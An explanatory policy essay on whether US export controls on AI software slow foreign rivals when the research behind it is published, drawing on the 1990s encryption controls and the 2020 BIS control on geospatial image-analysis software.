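# Do export controls on AI software slow a rival when the research is published?

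## What export controls cover, what publication exempts, and how slowing a rival could be measured

An export control is a government rule that requires a licence to transfer goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of "dual-use" items, meaning commercial products and know-how that also have military uses. BIS applies the Export Administration Regulations under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Unlike earlier export control statutes, the Act has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

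Artificial intelligence fits this system poorly because much of the field's work is public. Researchers post papers and code online, and companies give away software libraries and, in some cases, whole trained models. The US government still restricts particular AI programs and the chips that run them, with China as the main target. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted program can still read the published paper about it. Whether the restriction slows the company depends on how much of the program's capability it can reproduce from the paper.

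### The parts of an AI capability

The *method* behind a system that picks out vehicles in satellite photographs is a network design and a training procedure, usually short enough to fit in a paper. *Code* turns the method into something a computer can run. The *data* are the examples the system learns from, here photographs in which people have marked the vehicles. Training on them produces the *weights*, the numbers that make up the finished model. Training and running the model both require *chips*. Making all of this work together also takes people with the *skill* to choose the settings, clean the data and find out why a training run has failed, and papers convey only some of that skill.

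Methods, code, data and weights are all information, which costs almost nothing to copy once someone has access to it, even if producing it was slow (as with labelling photographs) or very expensive (as with training a large model). Cremean (2025) observes in *AI Export Controls*, a Berkeley law-review note, that a few lines of training code can contain a mathematical improvement that raises performance significantly, so a hacker may need to steal very little to obtain a method.

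Chips are different because someone with a full description of a chip still has to manufacture it, and the factory is the hard part. Jason Matheny, then director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought chip *designs* were fairly easy to steal. In a letter to the Commerce Department, *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) put the newest lithography equipment, which performs just one part of the manufacturing process, at $120 million a set, and the equipment for a whole plant at more than $10 billion.

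Whether a government or a company can withhold something depends on more than how easy it is to copy. Model weights are easy to copy, but a developer can keep them on its own servers and sell only access over the internet. A rival must then steal the weights or get close by training another model on the answers. Nobody can withhold a method once it is published. A state can withhold chips, though buyers smuggle them or rent time on chips in other countries. Skill is slow to acquire, and a state cannot take it back from a person who has it, but it can limit what that person sees next and forbid its own citizens to work on certain projects abroad.

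An export control on a finished AI program withholds unpublished code, weights and perhaps data, but the rival still has the published method. The delay should be roughly the time the rival needs to rebuild the missing parts with its own chips and staff, or to get an equivalent from someone else. That could range from an afternoon to years, depending on the program.

### What needs a licence

BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, and whether an item on it needs a licence depends largely on where the item is going. US-origin items that are not on the list can still need a licence because of who will receive them or how the recipient will use them. The best-known of these restrictions is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence, and BIS generally presumes it will refuse one. According to Cremean, the Entity List had 130 entries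 in 2018 for Chinese companies with military affiliations, and 532 in 2022.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines "export" to include any transmission out of the country, so emailing a file abroad counts. It also includes releasing technology or source code to a foreign person *inside* the United States. This is called a "deemed export", and it is treated as an export to the country of that person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. "Technology" means, roughly, the information someone needs to develop, produce or use a product, so an unpublished method can qualify. Releasing object code, the compiled form that a machine runs and people cannot easily read, is not a deemed export. If a program's source code would need a licence for China, an employer in California needs a licence before letting a Chinese engineer read it, but the engineer may run the compiled program without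 one.

A conversation at a whiteboard can count as a release, because BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* lists visual inspection and oral or written exchange. *Deemed exports*, written for staff at the University of Nevada, Reno, explains that the rule exists because working in a laboratory is an effective way to get sensitive technical information. BIS's *Deemed Exports* notes that the rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or people with protected status.

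The deemed-export rule affects skill only by restricting what a person is shown, but the rules on release once went further. The definition of release in COGR's *Overview of ITAR Regulations Handout from February 2001 Session* (2001), a document for research universities, also covered applying abroad the personal knowledge or technical experience that someone had acquired in the United States. The current definition leaves this out. An engineer who goes home and discloses controlled technology there may still break the rules, but the definition does not cover general competence, the sense of what tends to work. Section 744.6 of the regulations separately restricts the work itself. US citizens and permanent residents need a licence to support certain weapons-related and military uses abroad and, since October 2022, the making of advanced chips in China, even if they pass on no controlled technology.

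Whether export controls cover remote use is unsettled. For years BIS held that using software on someone else's server was not an export if the user did not receive the technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the June 2026 order cutting off foreign access to two models from the American developer Anthropic rested on the opposite view. BIS had also told companies that the rules did not cover renting out computing capacity, but WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the agency departed from that position in November 2026.

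### What publication takes out of the rules

The exemption for published material is broad. Under *§ 734.7 Published*, in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software falls outside the export rules once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Material counts as available if it is sold by subscription to any buyer, held in an open library, presented at a conference that the interested public can attend, or posted on a public website. Before publication, an author may also send a manuscript, an algorithm or a computer-readable dataset to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

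Published software is not "subject to" the regulations at all, so publication has a stronger legal effect than a licence exception. The Entity List restricts only items that are subject to the regulations, so a listed company can download a published paper or an open model as lawfully as anyone else. The text also contains no test of how powerful or dangerous the item is.

The section has two exceptions. Most published encryption software stays under control unless it meets extra conditions, and so do files ready to load into a machine tool or 3D printer to make a firearm. As of August 2026, the section had no such exception for AI. Even the control that BIS wrote in January 2025 for the weights of the most powerful models did not cover published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. The Trump administration chose not to enforce that control, and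 a rule effective on 19 November 2026 removed it, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The publication exemption applies only to "technology" and "software", not to chips. A processor that needs an export licence still needs one however much engineers have written about it, which is one reason a government that wants to restrict AI turns to hardware controls.

A related exemption covers research before it is published. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The rules do not apply to results that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers meet this condition if they are free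 to publish, even if the paper must first go through a short review to protect a patent or keep out a sponsor's own secrets. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exemption still applies if a journal rejects the paper. The exemption covers the results of research but not its inputs, so a controlled program that a company lends a university for an experiment stays controlled.

Under a note to this section, when a researcher or company decides to keep results restricted or proprietary, those results become subject to the regulations if they otherwise fall within the regulations' scope. This matters a good deal for AI companies because their choice decides how far the government's power extends. BIS has nothing to license if a company publishes its training method, but it can require a licence to pass on a method the company keeps secret. Secrecy alone already keeps that method from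 the rival, so it may be hard to say what the licence requirement adds.

### The three statutory factors

Congress put something close to this problem into the Export Control Reform Act. The relevant passage, section 4817 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, orders the President to run a standing process among government agencies to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The process must take into account:

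1. the development of these technologies in foreign countries;
2. the effect that export controls under the section may have on their development in the United States;
3. the effectiveness of such controls in limiting the spread of the technologies to foreign countries.

The first and third factors together concern whether a control can slow a rival who can read the research. Both count against the control if foreign developers already have an equivalent or can build one from public papers. The second factor is the harm the control could do at home.

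The section also requires the Secretary of State to propose each new control to the multilateral export control regimes, the groups of states that keep common control lists. If a regime has not adopted the control after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether security concerns still justify the United States acting alone. Congress also asked for a report on the results of actions under the section at least every 180 days. But the Act does not specify how to weigh the three factors, what makes a control effective, or how to tell whether one is. The third factor also has a gap, because a control might stop a program from spreading without slowing a rival. It might keep every copy of an American program at home while the rival writes its own version as quickly as it would have anyway.

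Cremean weighs the factors for AI software and opposes most controls, because many models are already free to download, American development depends on foreign colleagues and open code, and software is too easy to copy for a border rule to contain it. She allows that controls might suit complex, niche, closed systems, drawing on a 2020 argument by Carrick Flynn. Matheny had reached a similar view before the government issued any of the recent AI controls, but he made an exception for products that invite misuse by authoritarian states, such as censorship and surveillance tools. He stressed the dependence on foreign workers, arguing that more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers were immigrants and that rules on what they may see would drive some of the best researchers to competing countries.

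He also doubted that anybody could write the rule, because nobody can practically list all the principles, algorithms, architectures, weights and datasets that go into AI. A vague rule leads conscientious researchers to share too little and lets brazen ones exploit the vagueness. Enforcement is also a weak point. Just Security's *Competition, Not Control, is Key to Winning the Global AI Race* points out that without the source code or extensive access to the system, an official may not be able to tell a covered AI system from other software.

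An earlier software control supports the worry about drafting. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, the multilateral regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods, agreed to control "intrusion software", which is used to break into computers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020) recount that American industry objected so fiercely to the US version that the government withdrew it, then in 2017 negotiated a narrower text with many more exemptions. The episode shows how much a definition can cover, but it is weak evidence on whether a narrow, well-drafted control would slow anyone. Matheny and Cremean's forecasts are plausible, but they rest mostly on the nature of software and need checking against what rivals did when a control arrived.

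### Four senses of "slow"

What an export control should achieve depends on its purpose. Viski and colleagues write that governments used to control emerging technologies to keep weapons out of the wrong hands, and that recent American decisions suggest the aim could now be to keep a technological edge for themselves. A policy of denying weapons can count as a success if one army never gets one system. A technological edge depends on how far ahead a country is and for how long, so "slowing" a rival can mean at least four things.

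- **A later date.** The rival reaches the same capability, but months or years afterwards.
- **A lower level.** On any given date the rival's best system is worse. If both sides improve steadily this is the same fact as a later date, seen from another side. If the rival hits a ceiling that it cannot pass, no number of months describes the difference.
- **A higher cost.** The rival arrives on time but pays more, because its engineers had to rebuild something they would have bought, or because it had to use more machines to do the same work. Money and staff spent in this way are not available for other projects.
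- **Narrower use.** The rival has the capability but cannot spread it. It may have enough chips to train a model and too few to serve millions of users, or the system may work in one ministry and never reach the rest.

A control can succeed in one of these senses and fail in the others. Saying that a Chinese model has "caught up" describes only what level it reached and when, not how much catching up cost or how many people can use the result.

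### Why a lag does not measure a control

Release dates give a rough figure for how far a rival lags behind the leading developer, but not for how long an export control delayed it. Let *L* be the date on which the leading developer reaches some level of capability and *R* the date on which the rival reaches it. The lag is *R* − *L*. The delay that the control causes is *R* − *R\**, where *R\** is the date on which the rival would have reached that level without the control. The counterfactual problem is that nobody observes *R\**.

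A ten-month lag can occur whether the control slowed the rival, had no effect, or sped it up. The rival may have started late, with less money and fewer experienced staff. It may also face several other controls, and the leader may have kept its best methods secret. If the rival would have arrived seven months after the leader without the control, the control delayed it by three months. If it would have arrived after ten months anyway, the control didn't delay it. If the control pushed the rival's government into funding a domestic substitute that turned out well, *R\** may even be later than *R*, meaning the control sped the rival up.

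The control can also change the leader's date, an effect that the second statutory factor covers. If *L\** is the date the leader would have arrived without the control, the control changes the lag by (*R* − *R\**) − (*L* − *L\**). A rule that delays the rival by three months, and delays domestic developers by one month by shutting out foreign colleagues and customers, widens the lag by two months.

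A single result settles little about whether export controls work, as the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. In January 2025, more than two years after the United States began restricting advanced chips, DeepSeek released R1, a language model that seemed to match American equivalents. Cremean sets out two readings. The first is that the controls came too late, because DeepSeek had already bought a stock of Nvidia's A100 chips, but that tighter controls would eventually slow the company, which itself named lack of computing power as its main obstacle. The second is that scarcity forced DeepSeek to find methods that need less computing, so the controls helped produce a stronger competitor. R1's release date is consistent with both readings, although they point to opposite policies.

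Some evidence does narrow the range. If an equivalent was already on public offer when the control took effect, the delay cannot be much longer than the time it took to switch, whatever the lag happens to be. Records from the rival's side, such as a stalled project or a rushed replacement, can show that a control had some effect, though seldom how large. It also helps if one group lost access while a similar group kept it. Such evidence turns up unevenly, so it is worth putting the same four questions to every case:

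1. What exactly did the government deny: a method, code, weights, data, chips or contact with skilled people?
2. What stayed public, or was on sale elsewhere, on the day the control began?
3. What did the rival do next: go without, buy or steal a substitute, or build one?
4. How much delay can anyone show, in which of the four senses, after allowing for the rival's other handicaps and for secrecy that companies chose themselves?

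If the evidence can't separate the effect of the export control from the effects of those other causes, the answer to the fourth question is that the delay caused by the control is unknown, however long the rival's lag.

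## Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Governments and armies once did nearly all the work on encryption. From the 1970s, mathematicians and computer scientists also worked on it and published their algorithms, the exact procedures for scrambling, in open journals. The US government still tightly restricted exports of strong encryption products until 2000, so this period was a long test of export controls on software whose underlying research was public.

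### Forty bits

Encryption products were on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, and until 1983 every export needed its own State Department licence. The list also covered "technical data", so formally even a description of an algorithm needed a licence. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by a committee drawn from law, intelligence and computer science, gives the most detailed account of the system. The committee concluded that the controls were meant to let the government watch and influence what American companies were developing, and to delay the spread and use of strong encryption, which makes intercepted messages unreadable. Senior intelligence officials accepted that interception would get harder in the long run whatever they did, and were trying to delay that.

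Under a 1992 agreement between the government and the software industry's trade association, mass-market programs with "export-grade" encryption could move from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's much lighter controls. Export-grade programs used keys of no more than 40 bits and exchanged those keys using numbers of no more than 512 bits. Banks could buy stronger products, and the government generally licensed these products for the foreign branches of American firms.

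A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker who tries them all. The table gives the time to try every key at a billion guesses a second and at the speed of a single computer that a student used in 1996.

| Key length | Possible keys | At a billion guesses a second | At 830,000 guesses a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes | 15 days |
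| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years | about 2,750 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years | about 10²⁵ years |

An attacker who tries every possible key will, on average, find the right one after testing half of them. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, broke a 40-bit message sent to the browser company Netscape in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did it in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. A 40-bit key offered no protection against an intelligence agency, and by 1996 it offered little against a student. The National Research Council committee could find no analytical basis for the figure of 40 and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

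The controls made it hard for foreign customers to get finished American products with long keys, but they did not keep the algorithms from them. The US government published the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which has a 56-bit key. Two Swiss-based researchers described IDEA, a cipher with a 128-bit key, in papers of 1990 and 1991. RC2 and RC4, the two ciphers in the 1992 agreement, were trade secrets of the American company RSA Data Security, but both appeared on the internet.

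### Books, disks and a lawsuit

Officials treated the same program differently depending on what it was stored on. In 1994 they ruled that anyone could export a cryptography textbook containing complete programs, but that a diskette holding those programs needed a licence. Users of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), Phil Zimmermann's program for encrypting email, took advantage of the difference. MIT Press sold the source code as a book, with a warning in the foreword that it might not be exportable. International distributors ignored the warning, according to the mailing-list post *new source of PGP sourcecode* (Hortmann, 1995). Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, was rebuilding the program by scanning the book's pages.

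Volunteers repeated the exercise on a larger scale two years later. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how they bought the code of a new version in 12 printed volumes, totaling 6,000 pages, and carried them to Norway to scan. The book had gone on sale in mid-June, before the program was released. IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* reported that the proofread code was on a University of Oslo website by 13 August 1997. Foreigners who wanted an arguably legal copy therefore waited about two months. Those who didn't mind an illegal copy could get the code sooner, because a Dutch site had already posted it without any claim to legality.

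As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the paper, the source code and a set of instructions in English. He sued, and in 1996 a district court held that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking.

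Later in 1996, President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The new rules controlled source code on a disk or online but exempted the same code in print, though the government reserved the right to restrict print that was easy to scan. The rules also raised the permitted key length from 40 to 56 bits, which multiplied the work of guessing a key by 65,536. The Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* explains that, to use the higher limit, a manufacturer had to submit a plan for making products with "key recovery", a built-in way for someone other than the user to retrieve the key. The government was therefore also trying to keep its access to encrypted data while it loosened the limit.

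Bernstein amended his suit to cover the new rules and won again. The appeal court agreed with him in May 1999, by two votes to one. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs, and that a program is still protected as expression even though it can run on a machine. She also objected that officials had unlimited discretion, that an application referred to the President had no deadline, and that no court could review a refusal. On 30 September, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Hug, 1999, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*). The opinion therefore never became binding precedent. It also concerned source code, which people write and read, so it leaves open how a court would treat the weights of an AI model.

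That same September, the administration announced a new approach to encryption exports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Announces Streamlined Encryption Export Regulations* (2000) describes the resulting rules, which took effect in January. American companies could export any encryption product to businesses and individuals without a licence, and could also sell widely available "retail" products to foreign governments. The timing suggests that the lawsuit mattered, but software companies had been lobbying against the controls for years, and the dates alone aren't enough to determine how much each contributed.

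The government relaxed the controls but never repealed them outright. In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* dropped a 30-day waiting period for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the same agency under its present name, let mass-market products with keys above 64 bits go to most destinations without a licence, but only after a 30-day review. The duties to notify the agency and the special treatment of published encryption code also remained.

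### Counting foreign products

Opponents argued that the controls were pointless because foreigners already made equivalent products. A security company, Trusted Information Systems, had been compiling a list since 1993 and by March 1996 had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide, including American ones. The National Research Council committee accepted that there were many foreign suppliers, but it reviewed brochures and manuals for some of the listed products and found a good deal of poor design. A British product allowed keys of a single character. A Danish one used DES but accepted only keys made of letters, digits and punctuation, so many users would have fewer than 40 effective bits. The committee assumed that these materials described each product as favorably as possible, and the company had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the items. The committee had no reason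 to think that comparable stand-alone American products were better.

In *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the list at George Washington University. They put out a call on newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. They counted 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States, up from 656 in December 1997. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. At least 167 of the foreign products used ciphers stronger than DES.

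The last figure bears most directly on the controls, because a foreign product with a short or badly handled key is no substitute for a strong American one. A customer who needs only one product has plenty of choice among 167. But the count covers the products on offer, not how many people used them, and it was partly funded by Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls. The list includes Russia and Iran but not mainland China, which is weak evidence about Chinese capability because a program the Chinese state wrote for its own use would probably not have appeared in a list of products on offer.

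The survey also has examples of companies that grew by selling the strong encryption that American firms could not export. Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, could offer banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. It had half of the European internet-banking market by 1998, according to a government advisory committee report cited by Hoffman and colleagues. Baltimore Technologies, with offices in Dublin and London, sold a program that routed traffic from American browsers, which were limited to 40-bit encryption for export, through its own 128-bit software. Customers could keep using those browsers and still get the stronger encryption.

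The U.S. Department of Commerce, however, argued in a justification written after the 1996 transfer that the controls "can be very effective", because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and the countries catching up were mostly friendly. The 1999 count partly supports this argument, since eight countries, including Britain, Germany, Canada and Israel, made nearly three-quarters of the foreign products. But friendly governments did not necessarily restrict exports as tightly as the United States did. The National Research Council committee pointed out that in software, a single country with weak controls is enough to produce a competitor.

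A later survey, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* by Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), is often cited in the same argument. They gathered suggestions from readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter and checked app stores, Wikipedia and the code-sharing site GitHub. They found 865 products in 55 countries, 546 of them from outside the United States, and called these figures lower bounds. They saw no difference in quality between American and foreign products, but judged this largely from marketing material. They were arguing against a proposal to make companies build in access for the police, and they collected the data sixteen years after the liberalisation. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the list. The survey shows how widely the ability to make encryption products had spread by 2016, but it offers little evidence of what the controls had delayed in 1995.

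Schneier and colleagues also write that the 1999 survey showed the export restrictions had done nothing to reduce worldwide availability. But a count of existing products cannot establish what would have been available without the controls. There might have been more strong products on sale abroad, most of them American, or fewer foreign ones, because firms such as Brokat would have had less opportunity.

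### Who went without

The intelligence agencies cared about how widely encryption was used, as well as whether it was available. They collect a great deal of ordinary traffic, and an encryption program that people could install but don't is little more of an obstacle to them than no program at all. On this point the National Research Council committee sided with the supporters of the controls, judging that the controls had had a "nontrivial impact" in slowing the use of cryptography worldwide.

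Most customers wanted a word processor or a browser and took whatever encryption came with it. American companies made over half of the world's information-technology sales, and very few foreign vendors offered products with built-in encryption. A joint study by the Commerce Department and the National Security Agency, published in January 1996, found no general-purpose foreign software that had it. Corporate buyers were also unlikely to rely on a free program from the internet with no established company behind it. The government could therefore affect millions of people by limiting the encryption in a handful of American products.

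The size of the effect is harder to establish. Hardly anyone used encryption in the United States either, where the law allowed any strength, so lack of interest may explain much of the non-use abroad. The committee thought that lack of interest and the controls probably both contributed. The controls also affected American users, which makes them an imperfect comparison group. Netscape offered its browser both in a box and as a download, but the download had to use weak encryption because people abroad could get it. Downloading was much easier, so most Americans used the weak version. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit encryption module that American customers could replace but often would not. The FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products inside the United States. If the controls lowered use both at home and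 abroad, comparing the two groups understates the effect by an unknown amount.

Capable states depended less on American products. The committee reported that some foreign targets already used encryption that was for practical purposes unbreakable. Major powers tended to develop their own, which controls on American products "clearly cannot prevent." A wealthy government or a large corporation had the staff to turn a published algorithm into a secure system, while a small firm or a poor country usually bought ready-made products. American companies could sometimes lawfully help a foreign government develop encryption. RSA Data Security, for example, announced a partnership to fund Chinese government scientists who would write new encryption software, possibly stronger than anything the company could easily export.

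The controls probably narrowed the use of strong encryption for several years, but no evidence suggests that they delayed a determined major power in getting it. The scanned PGP code is compatible with both findings, because the controls did not hold back people who were willing to wait for volunteers to proofread 6,000 pages.

### The bill in 2015

Export controls immediately lost companies sales and made them pay to maintain two versions of a product. The National Research Council committee could only place the size of the affected market between several hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year. The controls also caused problems that appeared fifteen years after the liberalisation, in the software that protects ordinary web traffic.

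When a browser opens a secure connection, it and the server first agree on which ciphers to use. In the 1990s engineers included export-grade options in this negotiation so that American servers with strong encryption could still connect to exported browsers with weak encryption. After 2000 nobody needed those options, but many servers still accepted them. In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK, which let an attacker between the two machines alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server answered with a 512-bit key, the limit from the 1992 agreement, and several major browsers accepted it even though they had not requested it. By then an attacker could break such a key in hours on rented computers.

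Logjam, which researchers disclosed two months later, exploited the export-grade version of a different method of exchanging keys. The weakness was in the protocol, so even a browser without programming errors could be vulnerable. Many servers also shared the same 512-bit prime number, so an attacker could do the hard part of the calculation once and then break individual connections quickly. The researchers showed that both attacks worked, but this is not evidence that anyone had used them against real victims. The weaknesses exposed American users and websites as much as foreign ones.

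### How far the comparison with AI holds

Opponents of AI export controls often treat the encryption controls of the 1990s as a settled case of failure. Matthew Eitel, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, quotes the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, which holds that those controls made users abroad less secure and hurt American companies "with little evidence that they were actually achieving their stated goals". He dates their loosening to 1996. The harm to users is well supported, but the rest is too strong. The 1996 change was partial and came with the key-recovery condition, and a committee critical of the controls still found that year that they had slowed the use of encryption.

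An encryption program is finished once someone has written the code correctly. It needs no training data and runs on an ordinary computer. To use Snuffle, a reader needed only Bernstein's source code and a compiler. By contrast, a rival who reads a paper on a frontier AI model must still find the data and computing power, even if the paper comes with the training code. The two months it took to move PGP to Oslo are therefore no guide to how long a rival would need to reproduce such a model. They may be a fair guide for a small AI program that a competent team can train on a few machines.

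Encryption reaches a point where it is good enough. Nobody can try every possible 128-bit key, so a foreign cipher with keys that long protects against guessing as well as any American one, and a lead of several years in cipher design would be worth little. AI systems keep improving, so a rival that reproduces last year's model is still a year behind. If export controls can delay a rival, the delay could matter in AI even though it would be pointless in encryption.

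The finding about use carries over more easily, but it depended on American firms dominating the market, foreign products being awkward or badly made, and most customers not caring enough to look elsewhere. A government that has made AI a priority is more like the major powers that wrote their own ciphers than like an office worker who used whatever encryption came with the browser.

Publishing a model's weights makes AI software more like the encryption software of the 1990s, because the developer has already paid for the data and training. However, running the largest models still takes far more hardware than a 1990s email program did.

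## The 2020 US control on software for analysing satellite images

On 6 January 2020 BIS began requiring a licence to export software for training a neural network to find objects in satellite images. Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control* (2020), a law firm's briefing, calls this the first dual-use control written explicitly for a kind of AI software. The methods behind such software were mostly public, and the software was probably small enough to make the comparison with encryption useful.

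The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) classified the software as 0D521. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, so the rule applied to close allies as well as to China. The only licence exception was for the US government's own use, and officials decided applications case by case. The bureau said that such software might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or that foreign policy might justify the control, but it did not describe a specific threat.

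In the code 0D521, "D" stands for software and "5" marks a control the United States imposes alone. BIS had created this series of temporary classifications in 2012 for items it wanted to restrict before they had a permanent entry on the control list. Each classification lasted a year, and BIS could extend it twice if the government had proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement. Akin Gump's lawyers suspected that BIS chose this route for speed, because the Export Control Reform Act's procedure for emerging technologies would have required it to publish a proposal and take comments first. The 0D521 rule took effect the day it was published.

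### How the program finds a lorry

The definition covered software "specially designed" to train a deep convolutional neural network to analyse geospatial images and point clouds, which are sets of measured positions that describe a surface. A convolutional network passes small filters over an image to detect simple features such as edges, and a deep one has many layers, so that later layers can combine edges into larger shapes. The software also had to do all four of these things:

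1. provide a graphical interface in which the user marks objects, to produce positive and negative samples;
2. adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive samples so that their pixels vary less;
3. train the network on both sets of samples;
4. use the trained network to find objects in other images by matching their "rotational pattern" with that of the positive samples.

Suppose an analyst wants to count lorries at a military depot. In old satellite images, she draws boxes around lorries as positive samples and around sheds and shadows that look like lorries as negative samples. The program resizes the lorries, evens out colour differences between sunny and hazy days, and turns the lorries to face the same way. It then trains a neural network to distinguish the positive samples from the negative ones. When the analyst loads a new image, the network marks the likely lorries, whichever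 way they are parked. Rotation matters more in satellite images than in street photographs, where lorries nearly always appear upright.

Little of this required secret knowledge. The interface only has to record the corners of each box. Rotating an image by an angle θ moves each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ), and a common way to normalise colour is to subtract the average value and divide by the standard deviation. Programmers could use free libraries such as Google's TensorFlow for the training step. Carrick Flynn's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, observes that the core algorithms in AI software came from published research and that many were decades old.

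Even for the fourth function, which sounds the most specialised, researchers already had network designs with rotation handling built in. *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences*, from SPIE, the international society for optics and photonics, names two, RotEqNet and Harmonic Networks, and warns that a broad reading of the rule might cover them. The publication exemption would have protected any version already public. Akin Gump's lawyers wondered whether "rotational pattern" meant only that a program could compare pictures of an object from different angles, which might be a common feature of image-recognition software.

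The labelled photographs were probably harder to get than the code. Flynn stresses that training depended on enormous hand-labelled datasets. But 0D521 did not control such data, and the program's first function was to help the user create it. A foreign military with its own satellite photographs and enough staff could label the lorries itself.

### What the rule withheld

An analyst who cannot program needs these functions in one reliable product, and BIS controlled that kind of product. The table shows how much fell outside the control.

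| Item | Licence needed under 0D521? |
|---|---|
| Published papers, open libraries and published code | No |
| Unpublished know-how for writing such a program | No |
| Source code of the finished program | Yes, even to show it to most foreign employees in the United States |
| Compiled version of the finished program | Yes to send it abroad, no for a foreign employee to use it in the United States |
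| A trained network sold without the marking and training tools | Probably not |
| Analysis of a foreign customer's photographs, sold as a service | No |

Berkeley Lab's *Issuance of Export Control Regulations*, a notice to the laboratory's staff, confirms that the 2020 rule did not apply to the technology, or know-how, needed to develop, produce or use the software. Unless another control applied, an American engineer could therefore explain an unpublished design to a Chinese colleague without a licence, but needed one to hand over the program.

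Sellers could also avoid the control by leaving out one of the four functions. The law firm WSGR advised that such software probably fell outside 0D521, but that separate pieces that together performed all four were probably still covered. On that reading, a company could have exported a network already trained to find lorries, because the buyer could not use it to mark samples and train a new one. The buyer would get the immediate military benefit but would have to return to the seller for a network that could find another type of vehicle.

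The control also burdened companies and foreign workers inside the United States. A non-Canadian engineer on a work visa might need a licence to see source code he had written himself, according to Akin Gump. Companies that had exported the software before January 2020 had broken no rule, but they probably needed a licence to send those customers an update, according to a legal briefing on JD Supra. Under the control, the same briefing explains, the software became a "critical technology", so foreign investment in its makers could face a national security review.

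### The comments and the lapse

BIS took comments until March 2020, and the commenters disagreed. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce's Export Control on AI Software Causing Confusion, Industry Says* (2020) reports that the list of functions was so specific that Barbara Ryan, a policy adviser to the World Geospatial Industry Council, wondered which company or country BIS was targeting. A single product may indeed have prompted the rule, since Akin Gump explains that officials generally find candidates for these temporary controls when a company asks them to classify something novel. BIS never confirmed this and declined to comment for the article.

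Other critics thought the rule dangerously broad, because BIS had not defined its terms. "Geospatial" might mean only pictures from satellites and aircraft, or it might include the street maps that self-driving cars use. Akin Gump's lawyers said the rule might cover a panoramic phone video with location data embedded. These complaints are compatible with Ryan's, since a rule can describe one product in detail and still leave other companies unsure whether it covers them.

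The comments on foreign availability matter more for the question of delay. Ken Montgomery of the Computing Technology Industry Association told Export Compliance Daily that the technology was already widely available and that companies, universities and governments around the world could build it, so customers would buy elsewhere. The Internet Association (2020), a trade group, said that the rule covered widely available applications and could help foreign developers outpace American ones. SPIE claimed that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have exceeded what the control described. China is outside the arrangement and is an obvious candidate, but SPIE's article does not name any country, laboratory or product.

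All three groups represented organisations that the rule would burden, and being able to build a program is weaker evidence than having one on sale. Akin Gump had advised commenters to show whether foreign software was of comparable quality. The 1990s survey of foreign encryption products listed names and cipher strengths that others could check, but the three groups' statements give no such details. They make it plausible that Chinese organisations could replace the American software, but do not establish which of them had done so by January 2020 or how well their programs worked.

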